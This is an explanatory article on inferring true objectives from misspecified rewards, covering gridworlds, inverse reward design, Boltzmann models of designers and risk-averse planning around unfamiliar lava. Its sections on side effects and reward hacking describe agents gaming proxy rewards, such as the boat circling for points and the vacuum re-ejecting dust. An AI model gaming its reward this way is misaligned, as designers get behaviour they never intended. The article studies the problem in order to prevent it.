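# Inferring true objectives from misspecified rewards: the gridworld demonstrations

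## Rewards, gridworlds and what designers leave out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to behave by trying to maximize a numerical score called the reward. A designer has to write the function that computes this score. This is easy for chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It is hard for cleaning a table or driving a car, and the function the designer writes, called the proxy reward, usually differs from what the designer wants. The true reward is the function that would express what the designer wants, and the agent never has access to it.

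A literal agent treats the proxy reward as its goal and maximises it as written. An agent can instead treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward, since a fallible person wrote it with particular circumstances in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this principle to a simulated robot, which avoided lava that its designer had never thought about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) did without the written evidence. Its robot walked around a vase because somebody before it had evidently taken care not to break it. Both demonstrations take place in very small simulated worlds and need the same few formal tools.

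### A map with six cells

A gridworld is a map of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Here is a tiny one.

| start (dirt) | grass | target |
|---|---|---|
| dirt | dirt | dirt |

The robot begins at the top left and should get to the target at the top right. On each turn it moves up, down, left or right. A move into the edge of the map leaves it where it was, and the run ends when it reaches the target or runs out of moves.

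Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts. The states are the ways the world can be, here the six positions of the robot. If the map also had a breakable vase, each state would have to record whether the vase was whole, doubling the number of states. The actions are the four moves. The dynamics give the probability of each next state for every state and action. On this map, a given move from a given state always leads to the same next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there. The reward function assigns a number to each state. The horizon is the number of moves the robot has, say four. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and a trajectory is the path it produces. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

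Listing a separate reward for every state gets tedious on any map larger than this one, so both papers build rewards from features, which are measured properties of a state such as "this cell is grass". Each feature has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum. For a whole trajectory, count how often each feature occurs, multiply by the weights and add:

total reward = (weight of target × visits to target) + (weight of dirt × visits to dirt) + (weight of grass × visits to grass)

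This example uses weights from some of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments: +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot's reward is the sum of the weights of the cells it enters. The short route across the grass earns −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, and the detour along the bottom row earns 3 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.3, so a robot with four moves takes the detour. With only three moves it can't complete the detour, and crossing the grass earns the most.

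With six moves, the robot can now go down to the dirt, move back and forth, and step onto the target with its last move, for a total of 5 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.5. The optimal policy is therefore to delay reaching the target, although someone who gives dirt a small bonus presumably means "prefer the path to the lawn". Even with only three weights and six cells, the written reward can differ from the intended one.

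Researchers use gridworlds to isolate the effects of a misspecified reward. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes them as the simplest setting for the problem, with few states, few actions, known dynamics and an incorrect reward function. The robot can compute every consequence of every plan, so if it still does damage, the cause must be the reward rather than poor perception or a faulty model of the world. The paper acknowledges that gridworlds are unrealistic. Anyone can work out the correct reward function for a small map by inspection, which nobody can do for a house.

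### Why the list of omissions is so long

In Shah and colleagues' vase room, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door. The robot gets reward only for being at the door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. An agent that follows this reward literally walks through the vase. Its model of the room correctly predicts that the vase will break, but the reward function has no term for vases, so breaking one doesn't lower the reward, and going around it would take longer.

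A penalty for broken vases would fix the problem only in this room. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe an imaginary robot waiter that earns a reward of 1 for every dish it serves, with later dishes counting for slightly less so that it hurries. The robot has no reason to avoid tracking oil onto the furniture or knocking over a cabinet of wine, and in a power cut it would go on trying to serve. It might also split one dish into several smaller ones. Each problem could be patched separately, but the list came from thinking only briefly about one room, and they call it incomplete. Designers understandably forget such things, because people seldom think about preferences that the world already satisfies, such as the wine cabinet being upright.

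In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty in logic, the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, anyone would conclude that a blue object is now in the garden. But the two rules alone imply only that the object is in the garden, because moving it might have changed its colour. The obvious fix is to add a statement for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 100 properties, that requires nearly 2,000 statements, almost all of them trivial.

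Shah and colleagues draw a parallel with the frame problem in logic. A reward function is likely to cover the task but omit the "frame properties", the things that should stay as they are. The parallel is good but loose, because the designer has to specify which facts should stay the same, and the logicians' problem concerns only which facts do. A perfect model of the environment's dynamics would let a robot predict the effects of its actions, but would not specify which effects to avoid.

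The logicians' remedy doesn't carry over cleanly to rewards either. Logicians have more or less settled the technical problem by formalising a default, the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. The matching default for rewards would be a penalty on every change the robot causes. But people ask robots to do things because they want changes. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the case of a robot sent to get coffee, which under such a penalty might buy a cup instead of making one, since making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee machine. The robot needs to know which things people value so that it can leave those alone and change the rest.

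### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda, provides the standard vocabulary for these failures. It separates accidents in which the objective is wrong from accidents in which the objective is right but the agent learned it badly or could not check it often enough. Wrong objectives lead to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data, so more training does not fix them. Two kinds of failure come from wrong objectives.

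A *negative side effect* is harm an agent does while pursuing a goal because its reward function ignores some part of the environment. The agenda's example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. Leaving something out of the reward function makes the agent indifferent to it, so the robot will smash the vase for even a tiny gain in speed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the pattern back to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exempt his food and his family.

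*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy reward by means the designer did not intend. One of the 2017 paper's two examples is a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dust, so it ejects the dust it has collected in order to collect it again. The example comes from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. An early edition (Russell and Norvig, 1995) has a version in which the agent carries in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleans it up. The designer wants to measure how clean the floor is, but weighing the dirt is easier.

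The other example comes from a real experiment. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress towards the finish. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of winning the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

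A side effect arises when the true reward gives weight to a feature, such as vases or lava, and the proxy gives it none. Reward hacking arises when the proxy gives weight to a stand-in, such as points or dust, that usually accompanies what the designer wants but then stops doing so. The robot pacing on its strip of dirt and the boat are both examples of reward hacking. The distinction is not sharp, though, since the boat's burning and ramming look more like side effects of its hack than part of it.

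On a six-cell map, a misspecified reward is just bad engineering, and a competent designer would have written a better function. That explanation gets weaker with every object added to the room, because the designer has to foresee each interaction and the optimiser can exploit even one that the designer missed. Amodei and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it more fruitful to look for general causes, such as goals that the agent can observe only in part, or measures that track the goal until something optimises them hard.

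The agenda also proposed starting with a toy environment that has a simple goal, like moving a block, and vases scattered around, to test whether an agent can learn to avoid breaking them without being told to. One remedy it suggested was reward uncertainty, in which the agent assigns probabilities to a range of possible reward functions instead of assuming a single one. This leaves open where the probabilities should come from.

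### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

People's behaviour is an obvious source of information about the true objective. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Four years later Pieter Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IRL to tasks like driving, where a person can show the right trade-offs more easily than write them down. They assumed, as both gridworld papers later did, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

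The method has a built-in limit because many different rewards can explain the same behavior. Suppose Alice walks from the start to the target herself on the six-cell map and takes the detour. Both routes end at the target, so her choice shows only that three cells of dirt are worth at least as much to her as one cell of grass. Grass weights of −0.2 and −200 both fit, as does a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every path equally good. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that economists who infer preferences from choices face the same difficulty, which is known as the identification problem. People still use IRL at scale. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps model, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

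There is a second difficulty, which is that people slip. If the robot assumed that Alice always picks the best route, a single careless step onto the grass would rule out the right answer for good. Researchers therefore usually model the person as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that better options are more likely but not certain. The probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power β × value, where the rationality parameter β expresses how reliably the person chooses well. If the detour is worth 1.3 to Alice and the grass route 0.8, then

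P(detour) = e^(1.3β) / (e^(1.3β) + e^(0.8β)),

which is 0.5 when β = 0, about 0.62 when β = 1 and about 0.99 when β = 10. When two options are nearly equal in value the model predicts something close to a coin toss, and when one is far better it predicts that the person will almost always take it. Economists have long used the same formula as the logit model.

The robot can then use Bayes' rule to infer Alice's weights from the route she takes. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: either Alice has the weights above, or she cares only about reaching the target and gives dirt and grass a weight of zero. Under the second hypothesis, both routes are worth 1, so she takes the detour half the time. If β = 10, then after the robot sees one detour, the posterior (updated) probability that she minds the grass is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.5), or about two thirds. If β = 1, the same detour raises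 it only to 0.55. The result therefore depends a good deal on β, which is assumed rather than inferred from her walk.

How behaviour should be interpreted also depends on its intended audience. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 58 people cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which carried a penalty. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who knew that another person would learn from watching them went out of their way to cross several kinds of safe tile, and even looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A standard IRL algorithm learned more from the people who were showing the task to someone else.

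The two demonstrations differ in whether the behaviour they learn from was meant to inform the robot. A designer writes a reward function for the robot and chooses its weights with certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what can be inferred about the designer's aims from the written reward and those situations. Shah and colleagues ask what can be inferred about the people who live in a room from its state, seen once when nobody is there. The residents did not arrange the room to inform a robot, but it still holds evidence of what they did. A vase that has survived years of people walking past it is there because they walked around it, and apples are in a basket because someone made the effort to pick them.

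## Inferring the objective from the reward a designer wrote

Writing a reward function is itself a decision problem. The designer wants to choose the function that will make her robot behave best in the place where it will work. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized this problem. They were interested in animals, whose built-in rewards for eating or exploring evolved because they helped with reproduction. They used a fitness function to score the whole history of an agent's life, and defined the optimal reward function as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness over a range of environments.

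The optimal reward function need not match the fitness function. In one experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewarding only the absence of hunger did very badly. The best function they found gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some such penalty for thirst. The agent learned by trial and error, and the penalty presumably directed it to water sooner than its own experience would have. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis claimed more generally that a limited agent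 can serve its designer better with a well-chosen goal of its own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the form of the problem but made the designer the fallible one. In their version, the proxy reward differs from the true reward because she made a mistake or left something out.

### Running the design problem backwards

"Inverse Reward Design" defines a reward design problem as having four parts: the true reward, a training environment, a set of proxy rewards that the designer could write, and a model of the agent. The training environment is an MDP without its reward function. The agent model gives the probability of each trajectory, given the proxy and the environment. The designer knows the true reward only implicitly, in that she can recognise good behaviour but can't write down the weights behind it. She tries to pick the proxy whose resulting behaviour scores highest on the true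 reward.

In inverse reward design (IRD), the robot has the training environment, the agent model, the set of proxy rewards and the one the designer picked, and it infers the true reward from a space of candidates. That space can be richer than the set of proxies. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) let the designer write simple weighted sums of features, while the true reward can come from any space of rewards over which the robot can compute probabilities.

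Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what a person does, whereas in IRD the person only writes a reward function and the robot works out what behaviour it produces. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) later used a single scheme to treat demonstrations, comparisons and even switching a robot off as choices that carry information about a reward.

Connecting the proxy to the true reward requires an assumption about designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the more true reward its resulting behaviour earns in the training environment. The assumption covers only that environment, because the designer tested or pictured the robot there and adjusted the numbers until it did what she wanted. She did not check how the robot would behave with the same numbers in other environments, such as on a volcano.

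On the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms for its tidying robots. Its engineers change the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. The robot can then have an exact record of its training environment. But if the environment exists only in the designer's head, the robot has to estimate it, much as a new employee has to guess which situations the boss had in mind when giving an instruction.

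The proxy therefore supports two candidate rewards equally if they would lead to the same behaviour in the training environment, even when one of them is the reward the designer wrote.

### From the assumption to a formula

Take some candidate for the true weights, w. How likely is it that a designer with those weights would write the proxy that the robot received? To find out, the robot solves the training environment with the proxy as its reward and counts the features it would collect on average, so many cells of dirt and so many of grass. Call these counts φ. It then scores them with the candidate weights. The result, written w·φ, is how much the designer would have liked that behaviour if w were what she wanted. The Boltzmann formula turns the score into a probability, as it did for Alice's choice between two paths, except that the options are now proxies:

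P(proxy | w) = e^(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the normalising constant. It adds up the same exponential for every proxy that the designer could have written, so that the probabilities sum to one. The rationality parameter β now expresses how reliably she picks a good proxy. The formula treats her mistakes as random slips, which real designers' mistakes often are not. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior,

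P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × e^(β × w·φ) / Z(w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the robot saw the proxy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use the Boltzmann formula to describe the behavior the designer expects from the robot. They assume that the designer expects it to be only approximately optimal, taking each trajectory with a probability proportional to e raised to its proxy reward, which is why φ is an average.

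### Two routes and four candidates

Suppose the training environment has no lava and offers two routes to the target. Route A crosses four cells of dirt, and route B crosses three cells of grass. The feature counts, in the order (dirt, grass, lava), are (4, 0, 0) for A and (0, 3, 0) for B. The designer can write either of two proxy rewards. With weights (−1, −3, 0), A earns −4 and B earns −9, so the robot takes A. With weights (−3, −1, 0), A earns −12 and B earns −3, so the robot takes B. She writes the first. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that the robot always takes the route with the higher proxy reward, that β is 1, and that four candidates for the true weights have equal priors.

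| Candidate true weights | True value of A | True value of B | Probability of writing (−1, −3, 0) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = (−1, −3, 0) | −4 | −9 | 0.993 | 0.333 |
| w2 = (−1, −3, −10) | −4 | −9 | 0.993 | 0.333 |
| w3 = (−1, −3, +5) | −4 | −9 | 0.993 | 0.333 |
| w4 = (−3, −1, 0) | −12 | −3 | 0.00012 | 0.00004 |

For w1 the probability is e^(−4) / (e^(−4) + e^(−9)), or 0.993. It is the same for w2 and w3, because neither route touches lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero. A designer with weights w4 would strongly prefer route B and would write the first proxy only about once in 8,000 times. Dividing each probability by their total gives one third for each of the first three candidates and 0.00004 for w4.

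The robot now has good reason to think that this designer does not prefer grass, but it has learned nothing about lava. A more reliable designer wouldn't help. Raising β to 10 practically eliminates w4 and leaves the other three with a probability of a third each. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the probability of w4 to 13 percent, and the other three are still equally likely. The robot in this example never takes the worse route, but that doesn't affect the result much. With the noisier robot of the original model, w4 still has a probability of about 0.00004.

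The inference does not favor candidate w1 for being identical to the written proxy, or a grass weight of −3 because the designer wrote it. A true grass weight of −30 would fit slightly better, and −1.5 would still be quite plausible, with a probability of 0.62. The robot can infer from her choice only that three cells of grass are probably worse, to her, than four cells of dirt. The wider the gap between them, the more likely she was to choose correctly.

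The same proxy would have supported a different conclusion if the training environment had included a route C that crosses two cells of lava, and if the designer could also have written a third proxy, (−1, −3, −10). Both of the old proxies give lava a weight of zero, so they would send the robot down route C, and only the new one would keep it on the dirt. If the designer still wrote (−1, −3, 0), she would be sending the robot through lava when she could easily have kept it out. The posterior for w2, the candidate on which lava is terrible, would then fall from a third to less than one in ten million. The posterior for w4 would rise back to about a third, because she would no longer be choosing between dirt and grass.

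Such gaps also occur outside maps. In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, Alice tunes a program that buys plane tickets. It first picks a $6 flight with a layover, so she adds a penalty for stops, and it switches to the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She never penalises overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picked one during testing. They point out that even someone who saw her finished reward function would struggle to tell whether she would take a cheaper overnight flight over a more expensive daytime one.

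### The cost of the normalising constant

Without Z(w), the inference goes badly wrong. Consider a designer who enjoys every step the robot takes, with true weights (5, 5, 0). Route A is worth 20 to her and route B is worth 15. Using the exponential alone, the robot would consider her weights e^24 (about 26 billion) times as likely as w1, merely because they give larger rewards. Dividing by Z(w) removes this advantage. She prefers A to B by 5 points, as a designer with w1 does, so both candidates get a likelihood of 0.993.

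Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that adding the same amounts to the feature counts of every trajectory in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. It therefore makes no difference whether, for example, the robot's starting cell counts as dirt.

In the two-route example, Z(w) has two terms. In general, it has one for every proxy the designer could have written, and the robot has to solve the training environment again for each proxy to find out how it would behave. If three weights can each take 21 values from −10 to 10, there are 9,261 proxies to plan for, and the paper's harder experiments use 50 features. With continuous weights, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies.

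Sampling methods such as the Metropolis algorithm explore a posterior by comparing candidates two at a time, so any constant that the two share, such as the denominator of Bayes' rule, cancels out. Z(w) doesn't cancel, because it depends on the value of the behaviour that each alternative proxy would produce, and that value differs between candidates. Statisticians call a posterior of this kind doubly intractable.

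The two constants are easy to confuse. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper thought that the integral should run over true rewards, as the denominator of Bayes' rule does, and feared "substantial confusion" at the heart of the paper. The reviewer changed the score after an explanation from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Mindermann and colleagues later compared the two constants. Integrating over true rewards requires no additional planning, whereas Z(w) requires a policy for every proxy. They also reduced the computation by storing the behaviour planned for each proxy and reusing it for every candidate true reward, since changing the candidate affects only how the robot scores that behaviour.

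Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One is to draw a manageable number of proxies at random, plan for each, and add up their exponentials. They also add a term for the behaviour that would result if the designer had written the candidate w itself as her proxy. They report that this extra term helped in practice, and the two-route map suggests why. Suppose the robot samples two proxies and both lead to route B. For w1 the sampled constant is then 2 × e^(−9), and the computed probability of the proxy she wrote is about 74. A robot with w1 as its reward would take route A, so the extra term is e^(−4), and adding it lowers the result to 0.987. No behaviour scores higher on w than the behaviour planned for w, so with this term in the sum the result can't exceed 1.

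Both published versions of the formula for the sampled constant contain an error. The preprint by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives the candidate's own term as w·φ_w, without an exponential, where φ_w is the feature counts of the behaviour planned for w. For w1 that term would be −4, which makes the constant, and therefore the probability, negative when there are only a few samples. The conference version has e^(w·φ_w), which includes the exponential but omits the β that appears in every other exponent. This makes no difference in the example, where β = 1, but for any other value the term has to be e^(β × w·φ_w) to be consistent with the rest of the sum. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses a plain average over sampled proxies with no extra term, and assumes that every weight lies between 0 and 1.

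The other approximation replaces the alternative proxies with alternative routes. The robot no longer computes how good the behaviour under every other proxy would have been. It computes how good every other trajectory through the training environment would have been:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × [e^(w·φ) / sum over all trajectories of e^(w·φ(trajectory))]^β

The expression in square brackets comes from maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. It is the probability that a person with weights w would demonstrate a trajectory with the counts φ. Raising it to the power β gives the probability of β such demonstrations in a row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the agent "pretends like it got β demonstrations". It works out how it would behave under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if an expert had shown it β times, and runs ordinary IRL on the result. The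 more the agent trusts the designer, the larger β is.

With β = 1, this method gives exactly the same result as before for the two-route example. With a larger β, it can be overconfident. For example, a fifth candidate, (0, 0, 0), could represent a designer who doesn't care about terrain. She would write either proxy with equal probability, so the exact figure is 0.5 whatever β is. With β = 10, the approximation treats the one reward function she wrote as ten pieces of evidence, each a choice of route A with probability 0.5, so it gives 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.001.

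### Reading a reward function like a sentence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD with pragmatics, the study of how listeners get from the literal meaning of a sentence to what the speaker meant. Their example, in the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice, is the sentence "some of the apples are red". The sentence would still be true if all the apples were red, but listeners usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all".

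Bayesian models of this reasoning have two levels. The first is a literal listener, who on hearing "some" considers it equally likely that all the apples are red and that only some are, and on hearing "all" is certain that all are red. Suppose a speaker chooses each word in proportion to the chance that it gives the literal listener the right idea. When all the apples are red, she says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third of the time. When only some are red, she always says "some". The second level is a listener who knows how she chooses and initially considers both cases equally likely. On hearing "some", this listener assigns a probability of three quarters to the case where not all the apples are red.

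In IRD, the designer is the speaker and the proxy is what she says. The literal listener is the robot she has in mind, which optimises the proxy in the training environment. The robot that runs IRD is the second listener, and reasons about why she chose this proxy over the others.

The comparison also helps explain why a lava weight of zero was uninformative on one map and decisive on the other. "Some" suggests "not all" only because the speaker could have said "all", and saying it would have changed what her listener believed. Similarly, a lava penalty would have changed the robot's path on the map with route C, so its absence was informative. The designer had no reason to think about a penalty on the map without lava, because it would have had no effect there.

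A speaker in these models wants her listener to know what she knows, but the designer in IRD only wants good behaviour in the training environment and expects the robot to take her literally. If she knew the robot would interpret her proxy, she might write a different one. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked how many rounds of this mutual adjustment the theory should include. Hadfield-Menell answered that a designer who noticed something missing from her training environment would do best to add it, and that the model is meant for people who haven't thought that far ahead.

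Filan also worried about predictability. He finds the text editor Emacs, which does exactly what he types, much easier to reason about than Google, which tries to infer what he wants. Hadfield-Menell agreed that there was a tension, but said that for AI in complex settings "often predictable means predictably bad".

### What the prior decides

The NeurIPS reviewer who had queried the integral also asked Hadfield-Menell and colleagues what they proposed to do about the prior, while accepting that there would be no universal answer. For lava, the prior matters more than anything else in the model. The proxy is equally probable under w1, w2 and w3, so inference leaves the odds among them unchanged. A robot that starts out nearly certain that lava is harmful, or nearly certain of the opposite, stays that way.

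The expected weight of lava can be arbitrary because the designer's choice of proxy does not affect it here. With equal priors on the three surviving candidates, it is −1.67, which makes lava worse than dirt and better than grass. If w3 had given lava +20 instead of +5, it would be +3.33, and lava would look like the best terrain of the three.

In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that he and his co-authors had used a Gaussian prior "because we're being lazy". He pointed out that a robot that maximises expected reward will treat terrain the designer never considered as if it had its prior value. He thought this was reasonable up to a point, since for all the robot can tell, the unfamiliar cells might be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. But a Gaussian is symmetric, so it can't express the belief that surprises are more often catastrophic than wonderful. Hadfield-Menell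 suggested a prior that allows for rare, extreme failures. Filan objected that heavy tails wouldn't be enough if they were symmetric, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that the extra weight would have to be on the bad side. He thought it might then be easier to change what the robot optimises.

The prior also determines which rewards the robot can consider. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that IRD can't be expected to perform well unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or something close to it. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three colours would be unlikely to represent what the designer wants, whatever proxy she wrote. In their experiments, they relied on a cautious choice of route rather than building an aversion to unfamiliar terrain into the prior.

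## Avoiding lava: cautious planning and the Lavaland experiments

A robot that has run IRD ends up with several plausible rewards, but it still has to choose one route. Suppose the robot from the two-route example is now on a test map with lava. The short route to the target crosses one cell of dirt and one of lava, and the long route crosses five cells of dirt. After inference, three candidates for the designer's true weights each have a probability of about a third. All three give dirt −1 and grass −3, but w1 gives lava 0, w2 gives it −10 and w3 gives it +5.

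| Candidate | Short route (1 dirt, 1 lava) | Long route (5 dirt) |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | −1 | −5 |
| w2 | −11 | −5 |
| w3 | +4 | −5 |
| Average | −2.67 | −5 |
| Worst case | −11 | −5 |

A literal agent takes the short route, because the proxy has the same weights as w1. A robot that runs IRD and then maximises its expected reward also takes the short route, which has an expected reward of −2.67 against −5 for the longer one, so the inference has not changed its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why in an appendix. Planning for the average of several rewards is equivalent to planning for a single reward with averaged weights, here (−1, −3, −1.67). Averaging discards the most useful information the robot has about this map, which is that the candidates agree on dirt but disagree sharply on lava.

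### Planning for the worst case

Risk-averse planning makes use of that disagreement. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose, the robot scores each route by the candidate under which it does worst, and takes the route with the best of these scores:

chosen route = the route with the highest value of (minimum over candidates w of w·φ)

where φ is now the feature counts of the route on the test map. The short route scores −11, because of w2, and the long route scores −5 under every candidate, so the robot goes round. It doesn't have to believe that lava is harmful. It only has to be unable to rule this out, and to have another route whose value it is sure of.

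How long a detour the robot will accept depends on the prior. The worst candidate puts lava at −10, so the robot will cross up to ten cells of dirt to avoid it, but would cross the lava if the detour were twelve cells long. If the prior included a candidate that puts lava at −100, the robot would accept a detour of up to a hundred cells.

Many decision theorists would object to risk-averse planning. If the robot's probabilities are correct, going round earns it 2.33 fewer points on average, and on AXRP Daniel Filan put to Hadfield-Menell the standard view that expected utility is "the thing to do". Hadfield-Menell replied that risk aversion adds knowledge that the prior lacks, namely that some mistakes are catastrophes or dead ends. In the example, if w2 gave lava −18 instead of −10, the short route would average −5.33 and the expected-value planner would go round as well. Risk aversion produces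 the same behaviour without anyone having to choose −18. Hadfield-Menell also argued that a planner is only one part of a larger system and uses a simplified model of the world, and that a plan that is conservative in the model will probably do better in the real world. He offered this as an intuition and did not claim to have a theory of when risk aversion is correct.

### When an unlikely candidate decides the route

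The fourth candidate in the earlier example, w4, had weights (−3, −1, 0) and a posterior probability of only 0.00004. But the worst case does not depend on probabilities. Once w4 is on the list, the long route's worst case is 5 × −3 = −15, which is lower than the short route's −11, so the robot takes the short route through the lava. The candidate that causes this choice does not specifically penalize lava and is almost certainly wrong about dirt.

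In practice the robot draws a sample of candidates from the posterior instead of going through a complete list, and takes the worst one in the sample, so the sample size matters. With ten draws, it will almost never include w4, but about once in 60 tries it will miss w2 and have no candidate that penalizes lava. With 10,000 draws, it is almost certain to include w2 but also has a one-in-three chance of including w4, so the larger sample makes this robot more likely to cross the lava.

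In his dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) relates the method to Value-at-Risk, a measure from finance that gives the level outcomes fall below only some small share of the time. The worst of ten draws tends to lie somewhere around the bottom tenth of the posterior, and the worst of 10,000 lies far out in the tail, so a larger sample makes the robot more cautious.

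Some cautious planners do take probabilities into account. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compared several planners in a later extension of IRD, and the best one scored each route by its average reward minus the variance of that reward. Across the three main candidates, the short route has a variance of 38.9 and the long route has none, so their scores are about −41.6 and −5. Adding w4 at its true probability changes the long route's score by less than 0.01.

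Variance has a different fault, because it counts unexpectedly high rewards as risk. Suppose the three candidates put lava at 0, +5 and +20. All three favour the short route, and a worst-case planner takes it because its worst return is −1, against −5 for the long route. But the short route's variance is 72, so the variance planner scores it at −65 and takes the long route to avoid terrain that is harmless even in the worst case. Neither rule is clearly the correct one on this evidence.

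### Rewards need a common zero

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that he took a long time to find out why. The failure came from a property of the inference that had seemed harmless: adding the same number of points to every route doesn't change how well a candidate fits the proxy. Each candidate that a sampling algorithm draws therefore includes a different, arbitrary number of added points.

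Suppose the sampler returns w2 with 20 points added to every route. The short route is then worth 9 under w2 and the long one 15, so w2 still prefers the long route by 6 points. But the worst cases are now −1 for the short route and −5 for the long one, both from w1, so w2 no longer affects the choice and the robot crosses the lava. The extra points would not change an expected-value planner's choice, since the averages become 4 and 1.67 and the gap between them is still 2.33. Filan made this objection in the interview, and Hadfield-Menell conceded that the constants, which do not cancel in a minimum, might well cancel in an average.

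The remedy is to choose a reference and subtract its value under each candidate from that candidate's scores. The reference is then worth zero under every candidate, and any added points cancel out. As Hadfield-Menell notes in the dissertation, an option's value is meaningful only relative to the alternatives.

The choice of reference can also determine which route the robot takes. If the robot measures everything against the short route, the short route scores 0. The long route then scores −4 under w1, +6 under w2 and −9 under w3, so its worst case is −9 and the robot crosses the lava again, even without w4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the general rule that, in a choice between two actions, the robot picks the one used as the zero point unless the other is better under every candidate. An arbitrary zero in the feature encoding can have the same effect, even if nobody meant to choose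 a default.

They considered three references that someone might choose on purpose.

The simplest choice is the initial state. If the robot's starting state is worth zero under every candidate reward function, a robot that is very unsure about everything else will try to stay there.

Another reference point for reward is the behaviour that the proxy produced in the training environment. The robot works out which features it would have collected there and sets their total reward to zero. When it is uncertain, it looks for a route similar to the ones its designer approved of.

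The last is a summary of all the available routes. For each candidate set of weights w, the robot adds up e^(w·φ) over every route, then subtracts the logarithm of the total from w·φ for the route it is evaluating. The result is the log of the probability that a Boltzmann-rational person with those weights would take that route. It roughly measures how far the route falls short of the best one on the map, if that candidate is right.

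The example is small enough to try them all. In the table below, the robot starts on dirt and has six moves, all four candidates are in the sample, and the robot takes the minimum over whole routes.

| Reference | Short route, worst case | Long route, worst case | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11 | −15 | short |
| The short route | 0 | −12 | short |
| Standing still for six moves | −5 | +1 | long |
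| Training behaviour (4 dirt) | −7 | −3 | long |
| All routes on the test map | −6 | −12 | short |

Comparing routes with either standing still or the training behaviour handles both w4 and the added points. A designer who thinks dirt is terrible would also think it terrible to stand on dirt, or to have crossed four cells of it in training, so her dislike of dirt mostly cancels out. Comparing with all routes sends the robot through the lava, because crossing minimizes its largest possible regret. Crossing is 6 points worse than the best available route if w2 is true, but the detour is 9 points worse if w3 is true and 12 points worse if w4 is true.

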